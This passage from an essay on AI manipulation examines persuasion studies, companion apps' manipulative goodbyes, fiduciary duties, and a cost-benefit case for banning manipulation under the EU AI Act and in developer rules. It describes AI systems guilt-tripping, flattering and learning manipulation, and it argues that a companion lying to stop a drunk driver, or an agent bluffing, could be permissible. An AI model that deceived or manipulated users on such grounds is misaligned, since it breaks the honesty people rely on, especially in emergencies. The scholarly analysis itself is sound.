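These experiments don't show whether people would object more to the same words from an app than from a person, because none of the messages came from a person. Researchers could test this by showing identical messages to two groups, telling one that the sender was human and the other that it was an AI system. But mentioning an AI system also brings to mind the company behind it, so a fair test would need a third group, told that the sender was a human paid for every minute the conversation lasted. If people objected equally to the paid human and the app, they would be objecting to the money, and the parity argument would survive.

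### Sales agents and negotiating agents

Bluffing is acceptable among poker players because they know the rules, can leave easily, are roughly equal and all benefit from a game that includes bluffing. An AI sales agent on a website does well on one of these conditions, ease of leaving, since closing a browser window is easier than walking out of a showroom.

It does worse on the first. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a chatbot that had no such instructions. The first chatbot shifted their judgements, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Yet the participants didn't realise that it was trying to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is a small study, and the topic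 wasn't shopping, but people can't accept the rules of persuasion if they don't know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

The best evidence about parity comes from research on persuasion, which is not the same as manipulation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

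The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade people with information, so most of this persuasion may have been legitimate. The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they made more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. But the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner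 was making things up, so a dishonest seller's AI system would probably have much the same advantage.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters for politics, but it doesn't help someone who has already signed a contract. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that the conversations were by text and between strangers.

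A customer who bargains alone with a company's AI system may be even further from parity than one who bargains with a car dealer. The parity argument is much stronger when both sides have an AI system negotiating for them. Someone who buys a car every six years could then have an agent with as much experience as the dealer's, and both sides would expect bluffing. A dealer who had paid for a much better agent would still have an advantage.

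Even then, AI agents may have less need to lie. Strudler defended lies about reservation prices on the grounds that neither side can safely be honest first. People often lie about their limits because refusing to answer is awkward or reveals something. An AI agent could refuse every time, whatever its limit, so its refusal would reveal nothing.

The duty to serve one side could also lead such agents to bluff when they shouldn't. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends training AI agents to be loyal to the person they act for, except where this would break the law. A buyer's agent that followed this rule would apparently have to bluff whenever bluffing was legal and profitable, even against a widow selling her late husband's car by herself. If the buyer shouldn't bluff her himself, his agent shouldn't either.

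### Kindness as a policy

Tricking a friend into coming to her surprise party is innocent because you know she'll be pleased. An AI assistant that stores months of someone's conversations may have more information about his worries than any of his friends do. It also has no grudges against him, and he can use it at three in the morning. In these respects it may be better placed than a friend to help him, and sometimes perhaps to do so with a kind lie.

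In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect personalised assistants that talk like people to be especially helpful, but they see a danger that the same features will leave users open to inappropriate influence. A friend who knows your insecurities could exploit them too, but an assistant could usually do this to many more people.

Suppose a man shows a friend his first novel, and she praises it more than it deserves because she can see he's about to give up writing. She is making a judgement about him. Now suppose a company trains its assistant to praise everybody's first novel a little too much, because 95% of the people who ask need encouragement. If a million people ask, 50,000 of them get flattery that does them no good, and some of those may be about to quit their jobs to write full time.

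A friend whose white lies do good 95% of the time is doing very well. The company has the same success rate, but it adopted its rule knowing it would fail about 50,000 people. Its mistakes are also all of the same kind. A writer with five friends will probably hear the truth from one of them, but asking the same assistant five times won't get him five independent opinions.

Because it deals with so many people, the company also has much less excuse than the friend for not knowing the effects of what it does. She may never learn what her white lie led to, but the company can try a policy on a few thousand people, find out whom it harms and change it overnight.

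The company can't assume its assistant isn't manipulating people just because it is nice to them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with the help of either a neutral AI agent or a manipulative one. In the emotional decisions, charm and "pleasure induction" made up 61% of the tactics, and guilt trips only 5%.

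### Wrongdoers and children

Permission to trick wrongdoers carries over to AI systems fairly easily when it's clear who the wrongdoers are. O2 could assume that almost everyone who called Daisy, its AI scambaiter, was a fraudster. A general assistant rarely has such good reason to suspect a user. Someone who asks how much of a sedative is dangerous might be planning to poison somebody, but might also be a nurse, a worried father or a person considering suicide. A trick designed for the poisoner would wrong the other three. It would usually be unnecessary too, because the assistant can openly refuse to answer or suggest someone to call.

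Parents are allowed to steer small children partly because they are responsible for them, live with the results for years and have the authority to overrule them. The company that makes an AI tutor has neither this responsibility nor this authority, so it needs the parents' permission. Parents can't give permission for things they don't know about or wouldn't be allowed to do themselves.

This still leaves an AI tutor a lot of freedom. It can let an eight-year-old name a dragon if she finishes ten fraction problems, because she understands the deal. A tutor that shows exaggerated enthusiasm for fractions is like Greenspan's teacher who hides her doubts about her subject. But if the screen shows an owl crying because the girl missed a day, the company is making her feel guilty for upsetting an owl that has no feelings, and no one from the company will be there if she starts crying.

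Adults who use AI health assistants aren't in a child's position. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines an assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." It might be acceptable for a brother to say this as a joke, since he eats badly too and the user can say so. The assistant's remark gives the user no information about the meal, and it uses data he shared for his health to shame him.

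### Manipulation that nobody intended

Human manipulators want something from their targets, but it's less clear what an AI system wants, if anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a system could learn to manipulate people without its designers intending it. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation. Developers also train some systems to increase clicks, approval or viewing time, and manipulation may be an effective way to do that. For example, a video site's software might steer people into a very long series because those who have watched six episodes feel they have to finish.

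If manipulation has to be intentional, it might seem that nobody manipulates these viewers. One reply is to define intent so that software can have it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They add that this definition leaves open whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. But it's hard to test whether a system meets the definition, because nobody can yet reliably tell what a model is planning.

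In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) asks what it is to *be* manipulated, and answers that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. So if Iago had been a robot, there would have been just as much wrong with how Othello came to his belief, whatever the robot did or didn't intend. This account fits the viewers' experience, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular influence was unjust, which is what we wanted to know.

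Baron's view that recklessness is enough for manipulation seems more useful here. A company that trains an AI companion to keep people talking, and doesn't check how it does so, wants a result and is reckless about the means. Joan can sincerely deny that she means her gifts to cause guilt, which makes her less blameworthy. A company could once have made the same excuse for its companion's goodbyes, but it can't now that researchers have published the figures for its app.

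### What refusing all warmth would cost

Despite these differences, a ban on AI systems trying to affect anyone's feelings would rule out much more than manipulation. An assistant that responded to news of a death by first saying something kind would be no less honest than one that only listed funeral directors. A ban could also deprive lonely people of a benefit, as De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking to AI companions can reduce loneliness. Flourish's lack of manipulative replies to goodbyes also shows that a companion can be friendly to people without pressuring them to stay.

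A few cases will remain in which only trickery or pressure would work. Suppose a drunk man tells his AI companion that he's about to drive home, and nobody else is awake. A human friend could rightly exaggerate how hurt she would be if he went. The same message from the companion would be a bigger lie, because it would be inventing the hurt. But the people he might hit are in just as much danger in either case, so if nothing else would keep him off the road, the companion's lie seems permissible too.

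However, the condition "if nothing else would work" is harder for an AI system to meet. It can answer patiently for an hour, look up the price of a taxi and explain what a crash would mean for his job. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that AI systems persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information, these systems will need manipulation less often as they get better at honest persuasion.

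### Should AI companies be loyal to their users?

Much of the trouble arises because a company can gain from influencing its users in ways that are bad for them. One proposal is to treat the company as a fiduciary. The law professor Jack Balkin suggested this for online platforms such as Facebook, Google and Twitter, comparing them with doctors, lawyers and accountants.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) applies a narrower version to companies whose AI assistants people use over long periods. Like the UK Supreme Court in the car finance case, Lange holds that being a fiduciary requires an undertaking, but he thinks companies can give one through how they design their assistants. If a company builds an assistant to seem attentive, constant and concerned for the user, it invites her to rely on the assistant, and she may do so regardless of the terms of service.

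This is more convincing for a companion that asks about your day every evening for a year than for a shopping assistant, which can be friendly without promising loyalty, just as a car dealer can. Lange therefore looks at what the system is for, how much it encourages people to confide in it and how long the company expects them to use it.

On Lange's account, the company would owe its users four duties:

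- *Loyalty:* it must not put its own interests ahead of theirs.
- *Care:* it must find out about harms that build up too slowly for users to notice.
- *Good faith:* it must not revise the system for purposes that defeat what users reasonably expected from it.
- *Candour:* it must tell them what they need to know to protect themselves, including when it changes the system.

The strongest reply to the parity argument appeals to loyalty. A company that trains a companion to keep people talking has a conflict of interest. Like the adviser who recommends the right fund but takes a secret commission on it, the company is disloyal even if no one is harmed, because users can't rely on its judgement. Lange thinks the company must remove the conflict or keep it from affecting decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant. If it can do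 neither, it must stop. Lange admits the second option is hard, because engagement metrics are often closely tied to what the company trains the model to do.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) also proposes a fiduciary standard for conversational AI systems, but relies more on disclosure. A chatbot funded by payday lenders, for example, should disclose that when someone asks about small business loans. This would help a borrower, who could then look elsewhere, but it would do little for a lonely user whose AI companion has just hinted that it has one more thing to say, because she would still be curious even if she knew that the company profits from her curiosity.

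Erickson answers the objection that software is only a tool by placing the duty on the companies that design and deploy it. Another objection is that a loyal assistant would be overbearing and would, for instance, refuse to help a smoker choose a vape. Erickson replies that the assistant should act as an adviser, so it could mention the risks and then answer the question.

The best-known critics, Khan and Pozen (2019), respond to Balkin in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. According to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020), they claim that the information fiduciary model would solve at most a small fraction of the problems with platforms, and only by undermining directors' duties to shareholders, the foundations of fiduciary law, or both. *A General Defense* replies that they misdescribe corporate law. Khan and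 Pozen also fear that calling platforms fiduciaries would make people complacent about the platforms' power and less willing to regulate them.

In reply, Lange sets aside platforms in general and proposes fiduciary duties as an addition to regulation. This answers the worry about complacency better than the one about shareholders. A private hospital also has shareholders, but its doctors owe their own duties to patients and can refuse to recommend pointless operations. A companion app has nobody in a similar role, so the duty would have to bind the people whose income depends on breaking it.

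Even a loyal assistant could invent a story to stop a user from making a bad investment, as the financial adviser invented one about the restaurant. With no commission at stake, there would be no conflict of interest to investigate, so the company would have to owe the user honesty as well as loyalty.

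## Should AI manipulation be banned outright if it is only sometimes wrong?

Whether an act is wrong is a separate question from whether a rule should forbid it. A skilled driver who goes at 100 miles an hour on an empty motorway at 3 a.m. may endanger nobody, but she can still agree that there should be a speed limit. Similarly, if nothing but a lie from his AI companion would stop a drunk man from driving, the lie seems permissible. It doesn't follow that the company that makes it should build a companion that lies whenever it calculates that nothing else would work.

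A *bright-line ban* forbids a kind of act without case-by-case exceptions. People who think manipulation is only sometimes wrong can support such a ban on AI manipulation. People with a neutral view can too, if most AI manipulation would infringe some other right. Someone who thinks manipulation is always wrong might still oppose a legal ban, just as most people who disapprove of lying to a spouse don't want it to be a crime.

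The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for following a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. If the man really is about to drive, and the lie would stop him, refusing to lie seems pointless. A friend on the phone could reasonably think this way. But the company has to decide in advance, and it can only decide to lie to everyone its system classifies as about to drive, so it also has to count the cases where the system is wrong.

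### When rules beat judgement

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models, compares clear rules with case-by-case judgement. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on anyone's good sense, and make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly. But they can lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic thinks rules make most sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

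An AI system is especially likely to misjudge when manipulation is justified, because the facts that justify it usually lie outside the conversation. Irving may trick Tonya into staying away from her ex if she has lost her nerve, but not if she has changed her mind. Irving might not be sure which is true even after knowing her for years, and an AI system may know only what one person has typed.

The company also has a stake in whether its manipulation counts as justified. Suppose its staff test two goodbyes for a companion app, and the one that sounds hurt keeps users chatting longer. Research suggests that chatting can reduce loneliness, so the staff could sincerely conclude that the hurt goodbye is good for users. A rule against pretending to be hurt would exclude that goodbye from the start, whatever its supposed benefits.

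An outright ban is also easy to check. De Freitas and colleagues could count AI companions' manipulative replies to users' goodbyes using only transcripts and a list of tactics. If companions were allowed to use those tactics whenever it was in the user's interest, the researchers would have had to learn about each user's life to tell which replies broke the rule.

People would also lie to qualify for some exceptions. Suppose an assistant will write a guilt-tripping message for a user only if the person receiving it is doing something dangerous. A controlling husband could get one by falsely saying that his wife is drinking again. An exception that let the assistant manipulate only the user would be much harder to abuse, because someone who pretends to be drunk gains nothing from being made to feel guilty.

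But even that exception would damage trust. If people know that an assistant lies in emergencies, a woman who has taken too many pills has to wonder whether it is exaggerating when it tells her to call an ambulance, which is when she most needs to believe it.

### An illustrative calculation

As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI assistant has 1,000,000 conversations, and manipulating the user would be justified in 1% of them. Suppose also that it correctly identifies 95% of the justified cases and 95% of the unjustified ones. It would then manipulate the user in 9,500 of the 10,000 justified cases and 49,500 of the 990,000 unjustified ones, so about five in six of its manipulations would be unjustified.

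Let B be the good that one justified manipulation does, compared with the best honest alternative, and let C be the harm that one unjustified manipulation does, including the wrong to the person. Allowing manipulation beats a ban only if 9,500 × B is more than 49,500 × C, so B has to be more than about 5.2 times C. More generally, if p is the share of conversations in which manipulation is justified and a is the system's accuracy, the ratio B/C has to be more than:

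(1 − a)(1 − p) / (a × p)

The table shows how this break-even ratio changes. In the last row, the system manipulates only in the clearest cases, so it misses half of the justified ones but wrongly manipulates in only one in 1,000 of the others. The final column adds the harm from lost trust, assuming that knowing the assistant might manipulate them harms each of the million users by a hundredth of C.

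| Justified share | Accuracy | Rightly manipulated | Wrongly manipulated | Break-even B/C | Break-even B/C with the cost in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 53 | 63 |
| 10% | 95% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1% | Cautious | 5,000 | 990 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

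If B and C are equal and we ignore trust, the ban does better whenever the system's error rate is higher than the share of conversations in which manipulation is justified. At 95% accuracy, the ban does worse once that share exceeds 5%.

But B and C often aren't equal. An unnecessary guilt trip does little harm, while one that stops a drunk driver might save a life, so B could be thousands of times C. A ban would then do worse even at 95% accuracy. Praising a bad first novel probably does about as much good to one writer as harm to another, so there a ban is clearly better. The calculation therefore supports a ban on everyday manipulation much more strongly than one that covers emergencies.

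Even in emergencies, the benefit of manipulation is smaller than it looks, because only the improvement over honest persuasion counts. If honest persuasion stops eight drunk drivers in ten and a lie stops nine, the expected benefit of lying to a driver is a tenth of the value of stopping one. On the pro tanto view, we must also subtract something for the wrong done to the driver.

The cautious system is the best argument against a total ban, because a system that manipulates people only in clear cases doesn't need to be very accurate. But the last column shows that caution and accuracy don't remove the loss of trust, which affects all million users, including those the assistant never manipulates. That loss is also the hardest figure to estimate. If it were a thousandth of C instead of a hundredth, the cautious system would need a ratio of only about 0.4.

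### What the European ban covers

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to ban AI manipulation, but it forbids much less than its reputation suggests. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques in general, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerable people. Both are in force. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the EU did not change their wording when it amended the Act in July 2026.

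For Article 5(1)(a) to apply, four conditions must all hold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each of them:

- *Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.* Research before a product's release doesn't count, and the Act puts no obligations on people who use a system for purely personal purposes.
- *The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.* These include techniques that people notice but can't resist.
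- *The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.* They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have. A minor influence isn't enough.
- *The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.* The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on the user or on somebody else. Regulators consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

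The EU AI Act's ban is stricter than most philosophers' definitions in one respect. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, it applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. The European Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on how systems can learn manipulation from their training data. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken appropriate precautions.

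Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, because anyone can be lonely, so exploiting lonely users would have to fall under Article 5(1)(a).

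The last two conditions of Article 5(1)(a) leave out most of the manipulation that philosophers argue about. When a companion app hints that it has one more thing to say, it may well be using a manipulative technique, but losing a minute or two isn't a significant harm. The ban could apply if an app did this for months to someone who became dependent on it, since the Commission's examples of psychological harm include a companion app that fosters dependence and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

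The Commission also considers a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. It says the ban doesn't cover this chatbot, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. On the pro tanto view, something still counts against steering smokers by means they can't perceive. The Commission can accept this, because it asks only whether the chatbot does significant harm. But it answers that question by weighing harms against benefits, which a bright-line ban is supposed to make unnecessary.

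Words like "appreciably" and "significant" have the same effect. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission says that whether a harm is significant has to be assessed case by case. A company that breaks the prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

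Manipulation that Article 5 does not cover may still be illegal. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, and the Digital Services Act forbids dark patterns on online platforms.

The July 2026 amendment also added two prohibitions that are much closer to bright-line rules. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A company that releases such a system has a defence if it took reasonable precautions, but regulators don't have to prove that an image distorted anyone's behaviour or did significant harm. Such images are also much easier to define than manipulation.

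### What developers ask of their models

Some AI companies have stricter rules than the law. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to rules, and the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution as mostly broad standards. However, Anthropic says that honesty, though not one of the few things Claude must do or avoid whatever the circumstances, is close to being one.

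Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even the white lies that many people consider polite, such as saying you love a present you dislike. It also wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and never by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Claude may still choose what to emphasise out of kindness, and playing a character or writing a one-sided essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying.

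Anthropic asks Claude to be more honest than it would ask a person to be, partly because people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. Claude also talks to so many people that a lie which seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in the others.

People can live by similar rules. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi says he will deceive someone for a good joke only if the deception is harmless and he reveals the truth within a few minutes. He accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely than he does.

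Anthropic's rule forbids some manipulation that would be justified. Claude could tell the drunk man that he might kill someone, but it shouldn't invent hurt feelings to keep him at home. Anthropic has found, however, that training Claude on even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on how it behaves. This is some evidence that a model trained to lie in a few justified cases might lie more readily in others, in which case the calculation above would underestimate the number of mistakes. Anthropic uses the same finding to argue against imposing rigid rules without explaining them.

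OpenAI takes a somewhat different approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The February 2025 version prohibited models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. It also told them not to lie to users, but users could change this default. For example, a novelist who only wanted encouragement could ask for it. This allows for consent, which can stop manipulation from being wrong.

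Google DeepMind's rule concerns what a model can do. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company should take extra precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The rule might cover a model that could swing an election, but it doesn't apply to one that flatters novelists one at a time.

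These are the companies' own descriptions of what they want. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document.

### Can anyone define what to ban?

Philosophers have disagreed for fifty years about what manipulation is, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban it. Klenk points out that the definition determines what designers have to remove. If manipulation is hidden influence, companies should tell people more about how their systems work, but that wouldn't stop an AI companion from openly sulking. Depending on what must stay hidden, this definition might also count any message as manipulative if the company didn't disclose that an AI system wrote it.

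Some researchers prefer a broad definition of manipulation because the more it covers, the safer the resulting system should be. Klenk objects that this could burden designers with too many requirements. For instance, a definition that counts every influence other than rational persuasion or coercion as manipulation would rule out an assistant's condolences.

In *Manipulation* (2025), the law professor Cass Sunstein accepts that a manipulative act might be good, such as manipulating your wife to protect her from a serious health risk. He still proposes a right not to be manipulated, but because a general legal right would be vague and too broad, he would start by prohibiting particular practices. One of his examples of possible manipulation is a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" and then adds $90 in compulsory fees. A regulator can check for such fees without a theory of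 manipulation.

Sunstein also compares liars and deceivers to thieves, because they often take people's money, time or votes without their consent. The comparison is a good guide to what the law should ban first. It fits the hotel, and a companion app that uses tricks to take up its users' evenings. It doesn't fit the chatbot that gets people to quit smoking, because the company takes nothing from them, unless we count the decision itself as something taken.

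If a law bans only specific practices, companies can invent new ones. A rule against begging users to stay wouldn't cover hinting at one more thing before they leave, which De Freitas and colleagues found much more effective. So a list of banned practices needs regular updating, or a vaguer general rule to cover what it misses.

### What a ban would cost

The best examples of useful manipulation come from health apps, teaching and defence against scams. A ban that listed a few exceptions in advance could still allow much of it.

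A smoker could agree to use an app that plays tricks on him. The European Commission gives a similar example, a language course that uses subliminal techniques. The Commission doesn't consider the course manipulative if the company is open about the techniques and users freely consent.

Security training is harder, because a fake phishing email teaches staff nothing if they know it's fake. But an employer can announce that it will send some during the year, without saying when, and reveal each one afterwards. Staff can then agree to the practice and still fall for a particular email. O2 could defend using Daisy against scammers by showing that it had planted her number on the lists they use.

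All these exceptions depend on something an outsider can check, such as a consent form, an announcement or a decoy phone number. None requires the system to decide mid-conversation that it should manipulate a particular person. A ban with these exceptions therefore keeps most of its advantages.

They don't help the drunk man, who hasn't agreed to anything. A companion app could ask users when they sign up whether it may lie to them in an emergency, but few people would think they needed this. Supporters of a ban have to accept that now and then someone will drive, and perhaps kill a cyclist, when a lie would have stopped him. They can reply that people will be more likely to believe warnings about pills, gas leaks and chest pains if they come from an assistant that never lies. This may well save more lives than the occasional lie would, but nobody has measured it.

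### Rules that bind only some developers

A company that gives up manipulation may lose users to one that doesn't, but the risk depends on the tactic. Begging users to stay puts them off an app, so a company has little to lose by banning it. Hinting that there is one more thing to tell them doesn't put them off, so companies will find it much harder to give up voluntarily. That is a reason to ban this second tactic by law, so that competitors have to give it up too.

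Laws also have gaps. The AI Act protects people in the EU, but a company elsewhere may be free to use the same tactics on people outside it. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence are still bound by Article 5, but they can't easily control what other people do with the model afterwards.

A ban on manipulation won't do much to deter someone who uses a cloned voice to convince a woman that her grandson needs bail money, since he is already committing fraud. But it can still affect the company whose system he uses. The Commission expects companies to build in safeguards against misuse they could reasonably foresee, and a company is much easier to find and fine than a fraudster.
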